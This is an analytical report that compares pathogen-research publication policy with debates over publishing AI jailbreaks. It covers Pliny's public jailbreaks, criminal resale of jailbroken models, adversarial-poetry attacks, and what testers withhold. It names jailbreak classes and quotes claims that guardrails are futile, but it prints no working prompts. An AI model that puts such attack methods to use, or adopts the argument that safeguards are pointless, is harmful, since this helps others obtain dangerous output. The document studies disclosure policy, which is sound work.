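The government released the 2012 policy shortly after its advisers voted to support publication of the H5N1 papers. If the policy had existed earlier, agencies would have reviewed both projects as proposals, when they could still have asked for changes or declined to fund them. Reviewing proposals has an advantage over redaction, because there are no results to withhold if an experiment never takes place.

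The 2013 framework made publication part of the funding decision. An H5N1 proposal had to meet seven criteria, including that the researchers expected to share the information broadly to benefit global health. Read strictly, this ruled out funding an experiment whose results would later need redacting. In 2017 the White House changed "broadly shared" to "responsibly communicated" and also required researchers to follow any conditions attached to their funding. Epstein explains that sharing some results broadly could make misuse more likely. Under the new wording, which the 2024 policy kept, an agency could fund a project even if it expected some details to stay restricted.

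Another 2013 criterion, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. If a virus would never have existed outside the laboratory, knowing how to counter it protects people only from the experiment that created it. The 2017 guidance loosened the criterion, requiring only that the virus be a "credible source" of a future pandemic, and the 2024 policy dropped it. Agencies still had to find that the benefits justified the risks, but Epstein worries that researchers could now appeal to the unknowable future value of basic knowledge. The same argument could be made for publishing anything in full.

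The 2013 framework also moved the final decision from the agency that wanted to fund the work to the department above it. This only partly addressed the conflict of interest that Ehrlich saw in the NIH's role, because the NIH belongs to that department.

The 2014 funding pause arose from lapses at government laboratories, which had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these lapses involved making a pathogen more dangerous, but they made it harder to trust laboratories that did such work. The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017, when it adopted its own version of that year's guidance.

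The 2017 guidance also avoided the problem with fixed lists that H7N9 flu had exposed in Europe. The US health department had to extend its H5N1 framework in 2013 to cover H7N9. The 2017 guidance needs no such update because it covers experiments based on what they are likely to create.

However, that rule requires reviewers to predict results. Some researchers objected that nobody can reasonably anticipate what an experiment will produce, since otherwise there would be no need to do it. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether anyone should have started it. This is a good defence of early review, but some dangerous results will still come as a surprise.

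Early review can also miss work that researchers don't recognise as dangerous. The health department reviewed only four proposals in seven years under its 2017 framework. It approved two with changes, funded the less worrying part of a third and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said their institutions did research that might generate pathogens of this kind. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was not being reviewed. These policies all applied only to federally funded work, so a private company could do the same experiment without any review.

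### Publication under the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month the White House ordered stronger oversight and a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was complete, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and have serious consequences for society. The seven include making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Today, proposals for the H5N1 experiments or the 1918 reconstruction would probably be ineligible for federal funding or go to a new independent body for review.

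*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that researchers and their institutions still have to identify risky proposals themselves. The policy gives them stronger reasons to do it properly. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal is harmless, and a researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

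Its demands on journals are mild. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for such manuscripts, and editors "could consider" more stringent scrutiny than ordinary peer review. If a journal asks authors to flag the research in a cover letter, they must describe their precautions, any steps their funder required to limit information risks, and the status of their institution's review.

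The policy has more power over authors through their grants. Researchers whose proposals raise concerns must write a plan for reducing the risks, which can commit them to telling a journal about the work before they submit the manuscript and to other limits on sharing information. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety and security of research. A grant can therefore include decisions about publication years before the paper is written.

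The policy's broadest phrase is in its definitions, where the serious consequences that can make research ineligible "could include an information hazard". On its face, this lets an agency refuse to fund an experiment because of what people might learn from it, even if the laboratory work would be safe. The policy does not define "information hazard". Bostrom's broad definition would cover much of ordinary microbiology, although the policy does require the harm to be substantial.

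ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, states that the government does not intend to impede publishing, but it also lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's purposes. Agencies can safeguard that knowledge without impeding publishing only if they read "information hazard" narrowly. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

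Much depends on the guidance each agency writes. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the implementation date. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it had its own requirements in place.

The 2026 policy reduces the number of dangerous results by moving review to the funding decision, but it does little about results that already exist, which is the situation that started the H5N1 dispute. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must halt the work and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Apart from the institution's general duty to protect sensitive information, the policy leaves decisions about the manuscript to the authors and editors.

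Purely computational research is also mostly exempt, unless it involves countries, institutions or people that the government has listed as a concern. Microsoft's study was largely computational. The White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, but for now the detailed proposals come from researchers outside government.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

AI models trained on biological data can predict how proteins and genomes behave, and their abilities depend heavily on their training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that two such models did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of the training. One of the models improved when researchers later gave it viral data. This is a problem for developers who release open-weight models, because anyone who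 finds the missing data online can train the model on it.

They propose restricting a small part of the data before it reaches the internet, under five Biosecurity Data Levels with stricter controls at each successive level.

| Level | Kind of data, in general terms | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Everyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users, with records of use |
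| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits that make viruses more dangerous to people | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than the natural strains of potential pandemic viruses | Users who pass screening in advance |

New data like the H5N1 mutations would probably belong at level 4. The proposal does not apply to existing data, so it would not restrict the published papers.

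At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that somebody had checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. This addresses the Geneva experts' worry about recipients passing material on better than a confidentiality agreement does, because recipients never hold a copy. One drawback is the cost, so the proposal asks Congress to pay for a shared platform. Another is the lack of experience using such systems to train large AI models.

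Bloomfield and colleagues also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for all scientists, whoever funds them. They object to the NIH both paying for research and overseeing it, and to policies that ask scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated". They want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months and their decisions are hard to challenge. The proposal would cover more people than the 2026 policy and, if the board did its work well, leave less to interpretation.

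More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls of this general kind. Jassi Pannu, one of the framework's authors, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

The scheme puts its strictest controls on data that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour, on the assumption that a model cannot easily learn that connection from genetic sequences alone. This could turn out to be wrong, since some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. If models get much better at this, the less restricted levels would contain enough data to be dangerous, and the levels would have to change.

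### The NTI framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), applies a related idea to the AI tools themselves. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and would release only the lowest level fully and openly. Users of the other three would have to show that they were legitimate, with stricter checks as the risk rose.

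The checks would also depend on how people accessed the tool. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers and lets users send it requests can watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place. A developer that gives users the model itself permanently loses that control, as with any open-weight model. Carter and Butchello would therefore accept lighter checks for hosted access, so that more people could use a risky tool than if the only choice were full release or none.

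They also distinguish a model's code from its trained parameters. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge whether the developers have made an advance, while the trained parameters give a user the model's full capabilities. In principle, a journal can therefore assess some work without anyone publishing the parameters, which are the most dangerous part. Checking how well the trained model performs is harder without at least hosted access.

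Carter and Butchello want the checks to be fair to researchers in diverse circumstances. This is difficult because institutional email addresses are easy to verify, but some legitimate scientists don't have one.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, praises both proposals but doubts that university laboratories will adopt NTI's. Promotion committees have only recently begun to reward openly released software, and most would not give the same credit for a tool with restricted access. Hosting a tool for years also costs money. NTI recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, which would help with the cost but not with promotion.

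### The COVID-19 objection

The same academic raised a more serious difficulty in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates. The WHO did not declare a pandemic until March. Under the proposed data levels, much of that early research might have been at level 3 or 4.

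Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this, and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be. A panel would have had to decide in real time, perhaps before it had convened, and a short delay could have held up vaccines and tests. The post still supports the data levels in general, but argues that an outbreak exception must work quickly and without committee deliberation.

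The objection is weaker for the genome itself, because genetic sequences would mostly be at level 1, where users would have to register but not get approval for each project. Carter and Butchello note that GISAID, a database for sharing flu genomes, already requires users to register and accept its terms. Registration can be quick if the system is already running.

The studies of how the virus behaved are a harder case, because they would have needed approval just when vaccine developers wanted them. One remedy would be to open the data automatically as soon as health authorities report a new virus spreading between people, and let the panel restrict access again later. But the panel could not recall copies people had already downloaded, so a false alarm would release the data permanently. Any such rule would either cause some delay at the start of a real pandemic or permanently release some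 data unnecessarily.

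## The case for publishing attacks in full

Advocates of publishing working attacks in full argue that nobody can check a result they can't reproduce, that developers fix flaws faster when the public is watching, that attackers already trade jailbreaks, and that people deserve to know what the products they use will do. Computer security researchers made much the same arguments about software decades ago.

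### The full-disclosure movement

In the early 1990s, people who found software flaws usually reported them privately, to the software's maker or to CERT/CC, the coordinating centre founded in 1988. CERT/CC kept the details private while companies worked on fixes, but some companies took a very long time. Frustrated researchers turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, where they posted detailed descriptions of flaws and often the code to exploit them. People called this full disclosure, and a second mailing list took that name in 2002.

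The security writer Bruce Schneier defended publishing software flaws in full in a 2007 essay. In his account, companies ignored private reports because insecure software mostly hurt their customers. Researchers then tried announcing flaws without the details, and companies dismissed them as theoretical. Companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details, because the publicity embarrassed them.

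Most of the field later settled on coordinated disclosure, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave call a "hard-won compromise" between researchers and companies. Advocates of full disclosure can fairly claim some credit for it, because a company has little reason to meet a deadline unless it believes the researcher will publish once it passes. Schneier's own blog has since praised a more restricted approach. Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, to about 50 organisations. The blog's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called this, in many respects, the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged.

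Academic machine learning researchers often release code with their papers so that others can repeat and improve on the work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* announced a new attack in July 2023. The team released its code and argued that full disclosure was right despite the risks, because the techniques were simple, resembled earlier published work, and would have been within reach of any determined group. It had first shared preliminary results with several of the affected companies.

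### Who publishes jailbreaks now

The best-known advocate is a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter. In May 2024 he posted a working jailbreak prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after its release. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, he called publishing jailbreak techniques "a public service" and said that jailbreakers were in a way doing the companies' job for them. But he also hoped to show that guardrails and content filters were "relatively fruitless endeavors", and thought that removing them would probably be better. People can favour publishing jailbreaks whether they want stronger safeguards or none, but they would disagree about what the developer should do next.

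Pliny also helps to lead BT6, a collective of 28 hackers. The notes to Latent Space's December 2025 podcast *Jailbreaking AGI* sum up the group's attitude as "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested". Pliny chose not to compete for a $30,000 bounty in Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge. According to Web Directions' summary of the episode, also titled *Jailbreaking AGI*, he had run into a bug in the challenge's interface and then pressed for the release of the data the challenge had collected.

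Other jailbreakers seem to publish because they dislike the alternatives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who oppose posting powerful jailbreaks openly, explain that testers who join the bounty programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks must sign confidentiality agreements, and that Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed without its consent. Many jailbreakers post on X instead. People with this complaint might well agree to delay publishing if the terms were better, whereas BT6 objects to keeping the data closed at all.

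### Checking the result

A jailbreak's success can depend on its exact wording, the version of the model and the standard for judging the answers. If a report leaves these out, a tester who fails to reproduce the result can't tell whether the original claim was wrong or their own test differed from the original.

In June 2026, Pliny claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then a new model, and posted examples. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Both had reputations at stake, so outsiders had good reason not to take either at their word. A complete record of the prompts and answers would have given outsiders something to test.

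Publishing the prompts makes a result reproducible only while the model stays the same. A company that hosts its own model can change it the next day, and after that a failed attempt to repeat the attack shows very little. The argument from reproducibility works best for open-weight models, because anyone can keep an exact copy, but nobody can patch the copies already released.

A few independent laboratories could also check a finding without making it public, by repeating the attack and reporting whether it worked. Supporters of full publication can reply that somebody would have to choose who repeats the attack, and would probably leave out pseudonymous amateurs with no institution. This objection is serious because so much of the field's evidence comes from amateurs. But a better-chosen list could include them, so the objection doesn't establish that everyone needs the prompts.

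The argument is weaker still for harmful outputs, because most readers can't judge them. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. An expert biologist reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok and found extensive, actionable detail on high-risk topics, though the technical instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed. Printing the answers would not have helped an ordinary reader tell which parts were flawed and which were dangerous.

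*Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, another forum post, suggests a way to avoid printing dangerous text. A company would promise that its model will never produce some harmless thing, such as a story about Victorian England, and put as much effort into preventing it as into preventing real harms. Testers who got the model to produce it anyway could then publish the whole answer as proof. Publishing the method could still be risky, since a prompt that gets a forbidden story might also get something worse.

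### Pressure on developers

The best evidence that publicity speeds up repairs comes from ordinary software. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that disclosing a flaw made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But that is the effect of making a flaw public, which doesn't require anyone to publish a working attack.

AI developers have some of the same incentives to delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company may fear recording a danger, because people later harmed could use the record to show negligence. They also observe that Anthropic runs a confidential programme for weapons jailbreaks but a much more open one for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. They attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. If they are right, pressure works on AI companies too, though in Fable 5's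 case it came from the US government, which had reportedly forced the model's suspension.

It is less clear that pressure produces lasting repairs. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt, but Pliny said in the same article that none of his jailbreaks had ever been "fully patched", and that a few retries or small changes of wording usually got them working again. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares training safer models to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in computer security. The LessWrong jailbreak also combined techniques that had been public for years, which suggests that publicity alone is not enough to get them fixed.

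CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two attacks in general terms and stated that various affected companies had changed their services to stop them. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a researcher's claim that Claude was still vulnerable to exactly the same prompts, apparently for one of those two attacks, although Anthropic had marked the report "resolved". This is one person's account, but if it is correct, an advocate of full publication could say that the general description put too little pressure on the company, and that a public prompt would have let anyone check whether the attack still worked. However, Pliny did publish his prompts, and he describes much the same problem.

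So publicity probably gets a developer to respond, but it doesn't ensure that the developer fixes the underlying weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about repairs, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That would make published prompts more useful to a developer, though the developer could use the same examples if they were sent privately.

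*Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public* accepts the argument from pressure but would let testers keep their methods secret. Its author thinks current safety training is fundamentally inadequate and wants the results of jailbreaking to be visible so that companies feel pressure to slow down. If testers disclosed each method, a company could patch that one example and look safer than it is, instead of having to find the weakness itself. Withholding methods is a poor way to get a particular flaw fixed quickly, but someone who wants to embarrass developers need not publish working attacks.

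### What attackers already have

Criminals trade access to jailbroken models. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes research that found a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Google indexes the service, which has a public pricing page with five tiers. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports on a Russian-speaking actor who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Honest testers don't stop any of this by keeping quiet, and publishing might disrupt it, because a seller's secret method loses its value once the developer learns of it and blocks it.

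Defenders also have trouble getting information privately. The LessWrong author found it extremely difficult to coordinate disclosure across companies because their procedures differed and some had none. A public post reaches every affected developer at once, including small ones testers would not have thought to contact. For an attack that works on many models, this may be the most practical argument for publishing in full.

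But the market also suggests that jailbreaks are not equally available to everyone. If every criminal could easily find a working method, fewer would pay a monthly fee for one. Some customers may be paying for convenience, and others can avoid jailbreaks altogether. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) covers a service that sells access to an uncensored model. Even so, a free prompt could reach people who would never have paid or known where to look. Sales show that some attackers have working methods, but they don't show that publishing adds nothing. Measurements of what attackers can find for themselves would be better evidence.

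### What users need to know

In August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models and said they resisted jailbreaks about as well as its o4-mini model on established tests. Within a day, Pliny announced that he had broken them. OpenAI was offering $500,000 in a challenge for reporting new risks, but he went public instead of submitting his findings privately (Dataconomy, *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, 2025). His announcement quickly showed the public that OpenAI's test results did not guarantee the models would resist jailbreaks.

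A business choosing a model could have learned that from the announcement alone, without the means to repeat the attack. But Pliny's wider argument requires a working prompt. He told VentureBeat that jailbreaks also unlock useful things that companies block, such as medical and financial analysis, and the GPT-4o prompt reportedly let people ask the model to interpret X-ray images. Anyone who believes users are entitled to these uses will want to give them the prompt. The same prompt may also unlock answers that endanger other people, and whoever publishes it can't control how readers use it.

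### When nobody can patch the flaw

The case for full disclosure depends on somebody being able to act on the information, but sometimes no software patch is possible. In June 2026, for example, security researchers published an attack on a hardware flaw in older iPhones, which TechSpot covered in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*. An advocate of full disclosure could say that waiting would have been pointless, since no fix was coming, and that owners who know about the flaw can at least replace their phones.

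This reasoning doesn't apply well to the most serious jailbreaks. The owner of a vulnerable phone is the likely victim and can take precautions after reading the report. If a jailbreak helps somebody build a weapon, the victims may never have used the model, and they can't protect themselves by switching to another one. Publication still helps if it leads the developer to act, but it gives the people in danger almost nothing they can use.

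Developers can't patch the released copies of an open-weight model, but supporters of full publication reply that safeguards on such models were never going to hold, so one more jailbreak changes little. The Latent Space notes make a related argument about all models, calling guardrails "security theater" and locking models down futile when open models are close behind. That may be true of a weak model, but it is a bad reason to publish an attack on a model with dangerous abilities that freely available ones lack.

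The other reply is that developers can learn from a published attack before they release the next version. They don't always do so. For example, the old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Jailbreaks are also unusually easy to copy. A laboratory method may take months of practice to reproduce, but anyone could paste Pliny's GPT-4o prompt into ChatGPT. In software security, attackers have been quick to reuse published work. The Slammer worm of January 2003 drew on demonstration code that a researcher had released the year before. It spread around the world within minutes, although Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier. In October 2026 a security firm mistakenly published a video of an attack on newly discovered software flaws. According to an account on Simon Willison's weblog, the video revealed only limited details, but copies kept circulating after the firm deleted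 it and helped others build working attacks sooner.

Supporters can reply that a hosted AI model is easier to repair than the software in those cases. Slammer spread because thousands of organisations had not installed the patch, whereas an AI company can block a prompt for every user at once. If the company acts within hours and the jailbreak produces nothing worse than offensive jokes, publishing it in full probably does little harm. Those hours matter much more if the jailbreak produces weapons information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that attackers could use that time to collect dangerous answers, which they would keep after the fix.

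Withholding an attack is hardest to defend when the developer never replies, because the flaw stays open and someone malicious may find it independently. Publishing the prompt might force a repair, but it would first give the attack to everyone who had not found it. A tester could instead begin by announcing the failure and the company's silence, without releasing the prompt.

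## The case for publishing findings without the working attack

Some testers think a public report should state that a weakness exists, how severe it is and what class of attack exploits it, which are the first three levels of the five-level scale. They would leave out the prompts, the code and the harmful outputs. Some of them also publish the mechanism, which is level 4, while others withhold it.

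People who favor withholding working attacks argue mainly that publication is irreversible. A tester who withholds a prompt can still release it next year, but nobody can recall one already online. For this reason, Maple and colleagues treated every decision about releasing MLCommons' benchmark material as irreversible, and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause instead of the harm they expected. This is a good reason for a tester who is unsure about a prompt to withhold it at first, but a weaker reason to withhold it forever, because the tester may later learn that the prompt is harmless or that the developer has blocked it.

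The AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, takes a similar view. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, it advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default but to practise "selective disclosure". It warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook", so evaluators should withhold whatever could help somebody misuse a model. They should still explain how they built and validated the test, and could write harmless examples to show what its items are like.

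### What testers withhold now

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce generally tells both the developer and the public about new security vulnerabilities, usually no more than 60 days apart. One exception, for information hazards, lets Transluce withhold anything that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as child sexual abuse material or specific details that would help somebody produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. This exception applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can patch. Transluce may still give the developer specifics that it withholds from the public.

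Transluce makes a separate exception to protect "evaluation integrity". It says it will try to provide specific, reproducible examples of the flaws it discloses, but may hold back "a subset of particular attack strings" so that it can still measure the wider problem and check whether a developer has fixed it. Readers can therefore expect some working examples for an ordinary flaw.

MLCommons is stricter about what it publishes. Maple and colleagues published their classification of attacks, their scoring rules, the error rates of their automated judge and an overall grade for each model. They withheld the prompts, the code, the judge's instructions and decision thresholds, and even the identity of the specific attacks within each category. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions.

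Academic authors mostly decide for themselves how much detail to publish, often in a short ethics statement. *JailBound* (2026) covers this in one sentence of a standard checklist. The table compares that sentence with the statements in *REPRO* (2026), *PAST2HARM* (2026), *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) and *ADVERSA*, and uses only what the papers say about disclosure.

| Paper | What the public gets | What the authors withhold | Who else gets more |
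|---|---|---|---|
| *JailBound* | Code and aggregate results | Attack records, generated prompts, trained models | Nobody named in the statement |
| *REPRO* | Code, a library of strategies and starting prompts | The full set of attacks it discovered | Developers of the tested models, if they ask |
| *PAST2HARM* | An abstract account of the prompts and part of the dataset | Sensitive images and the rest of the dataset | Vetted safety researchers who sign a data-use agreement |
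| *Involuntary In-Context Learning* | Prompt templates without the harmful content, and shortened outputs | Full outputs | OpenAI, before publication; researchers who ask for a legitimate purpose |
| *ADVERSA* | Code, an attacker model and test logs | Successful prompts and two of the five test goals | Researchers who ask |

*REPRO* and *ADVERSA* withhold the attacks they found but release tools for finding more. This is an odd choice, because although withholding the prompts stops people from simply copying them, somebody with the tool and enough computing power could produce new ones. *REPRO* defends its release on the grounds that simpler automated tools are already widely available. That may be true, but the more its tool improves on those, the weaker this defence becomes.

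*ADVERSA* also gave developers no notice before publication, on the grounds that the general kinds of framing were already well known. Yet it withheld the exact wording because that could give attackers "operational uplift". If the wording was useful enough to attackers to be worth withholding, developers could probably have used it too.

One researcher was more careful with a universal jailbreak that combined known techniques. The researcher worried that even a general description might let somebody rebuild it. The arguments for publishing one were that each technique had been in the public literature for years and that other testers had recently published a similar amount of detail. The researcher had also contacted the companies that had a way to receive reports. The published account shows how much the jailbreak depended on each component, but identifies the components only by number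 so that readers can't tell which is which. Companies and government institutes can ask for a private report.

The same researcher had turned a tool for generating research data into the jailbreak within a few hours. The researcher now advises others to ask, before releasing a tool, how many changes would turn it into an attack. *REPRO* and *ADVERSA* could usefully have answered that question in their statements.

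### Three reasons for withholding

Testers often conflate different reasons for withholding attacks. In its FAQ on an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons said at one point that it kept the attacks secret "to preserve benchmark integrity" and at another that it did so "to avoid enabling malicious use". Both reasons are legitimate, but they call for withholding different things from different people.

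Preventing misuse by attackers justifies withholding prompts and harmful outputs from the public, but not from the developer, who needs the prompts to fix the flaw. Once the developer has blocked the attack, this reason mostly stops applying to the prompt, but it still applies to any dangerous output.

Publishing a test's prompts can make the test less usable, mainly because developers can raise their scores by training on them. This would be a problem even for a harmless arithmetic exam. The AAIMES Network thinks testers need to withhold a large proportion of their items to reduce the risk substantially, since a developer can use the released ones to generate more training material. Evaluators have not yet settled how large that proportion should be.

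By this reasoning, Maple and colleagues would withhold a benchmark's prompts even from developers, telling them only the general failure mechanism and the safety property it affects. That is reasonable for a benchmark built from known attacks, but it would be a bad policy for a newly discovered weapons jailbreak, because repairing the flaw matters more than keeping the benchmark score meaningful. Transluce's approach suits that case better, since a tester can give the developer representative examples and keep others to check the repair.

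**Protecting a developer's reputation** means protecting its standing with customers, investors and regulators. This position says testers should publish the facts that would embarrass a company, namely the model's name and how often its safeguards failed. None of the policies and statements above gives reputation as a reason for withholding information, but it can still influence what gets published, for example through contracts. Transluce makes an exception to its policy for binding agreements, including the non-disclosure terms that may come with privileged access to a company's systems. It promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as those terms allow.

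Testers can also cite misuse as a reason to withhold a model's name, which protects the company that made it. The researcher with the universal jailbreak noted that naming the most vulnerable models might send attackers to them. This is partly true, but an attacker can find a weak model by trying several, while most customers don't have the skill to test even one. Hiding the name therefore does more harm to customers than to attackers. MLCommons anonymised the results of its earlier version, which covered 39 text models, and listed the anonymity as a limitation.

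Maple and colleagues withhold each model's score on each hazard until they can report margins of error, a condition that came from one of MLCommons' member organisations. Accuracy is a real concern, because the automated judge tends to call safe answers unsafe, which would make models look worse than they are. A sceptic might still suspect the industry of protecting itself, since several of the researchers work for companies that develop AI models. But they expect to publish the scores once they can measure the error properly, including those for child sexual exploitation, which child-safety experts told them would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The exception is mass-casualty weapons, for which they expect never to publish anything more specific than results pooled across all the models.

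Maple and colleagues named the evidence that would settle the matter, which would be easier for a tester worried about accuracy than for one protecting a company's image.

### Rebuilding an attack from its description

Withholding the prompts achieves little if a skilled reader can rebuild the attack from the description. Simple attacks are the hardest to describe safely. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the operational details for safety and prints a harmless verse about baking a cake instead. But the title alone reveals the class of attack, and if the attack is as easy as the researchers say, leaving out the prompts protects very little. They told WIRED, in *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), that it was "probably easier than one might think", and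 gave this as their reason for being cautious. One of them described the poems as something "that almost everybody can do", according to Landymore, in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*.

Software may make attacks even easier to rebuild. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents turn jailbreak papers into running code, using only the text if there is no official code.

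Supporters of withholding can reply that they worry more about amateurs than about skilled readers, as the NSABB did with the H5N1 papers. This reply is weaker for jailbreaks, because rebuilding one takes a computer and some patience but no laboratory skill, and AI agents may soon do much of the tedious work.

A better reply is that exact wording matters. *Jailbreak Foundry* warns, in explaining its design, that small departures from the original prompts can materially change how an attack behaves. Somebody working from a general description must therefore experiment, which takes time and gives the developer a chance to notice and ban the account. Withholding the prompts makes the attack harder but not impossible. The extra work could be substantial for a complicated jailbreak, but it is close to nothing for one that almost everybody can do.

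Authors can also disclose less. The AAIMES Network wants evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from a report before deciding what to share, and to describe their tests so that readers can't work out the technique. For a very simple attack, this might mean publishing only the severity and the affected models until the developers have responded, and naming the class of attack later. The numbered components in the universal jailbreak report were a milder version of this. Bisconti and colleagues withheld the prompts but named the class in the title, so the secrecy reduced the paper's scientific value while giving little protection.

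*Involuntary In-Context Learning* argues in its ethics statement that concealing the method has "limited security benefit" because anybody who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. This confuses how easy an attack is to use with how easy it is to discover. Anyone can type the code to a locked cupboard, but the code is still worth keeping secret. If an attack takes no skill, people's ignorance of it may be the only thing that stops them from using it. The argument would work if attackers had already found the method, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

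The paper's treatment of harmful outputs is easier to defend. The paper includes only short extracts and paraphrases the most sensitive one, leaving out the specifics. A description of an attack might help a reader rebuild it, but won't reproduce a dangerous answer that the model gave before the developer fixed the flaw. This objection therefore doesn't defeat the case for withholding outputs, even where it defeats the case for withholding the method.

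### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The other objection is that authors who withhold their evidence can exaggerate. Schneier, in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, disagreed with keeping the poems secret and wrote, "They should release their data." A commenter on his post relayed AI industry critic David Gerard's view that such papers are really marketing. Seven of the paper's ten authors list an affiliation with DEXAI, which the same commenter described as an AI ethics services company.

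None of this shows that the results are wrong, but secrecy can make a finding sound more important, as the headlines about nuclear weapons and dangerous incantations suggest. The verse about the cake shows what the prompts looked like, but readers can't use it to check the finding, because explaining how to bake a cake is not a safety failure.

A paper can exaggerate an attack's success rate in good faith and badly mislead its readers, because the rate depends heavily on how the testers count successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the answers in different ways. One class of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when they searched the answers for keywords, but only 2.7% when an AI model graded them against more detailed instructions. In a separate experiment, they used no jailbreak and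 asked for 100 answers to each harmful request. The success rate was 100% with the keyword method and 50% with the AI grader.

These numbers also suggest a reply to the objection. To spot this kind of error, readers need to know how the authors defined success, how many attempts they allowed and how reliable the judge was. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting such details, and authors can and should do so even when they withhold the working prompts. Maple and colleagues did much of this by publishing their scoring rules and the judge's error rates.

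Openness about scoring does not protect readers from authors who misreport what happened or choose their best examples, so somebody else has to see the evidence. Maple and colleagues say verification should rely on retained records and independent review, not on a developer's word. Verification so far has included a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own member organisations, which is better than no review but less convincing than one by an outsider.

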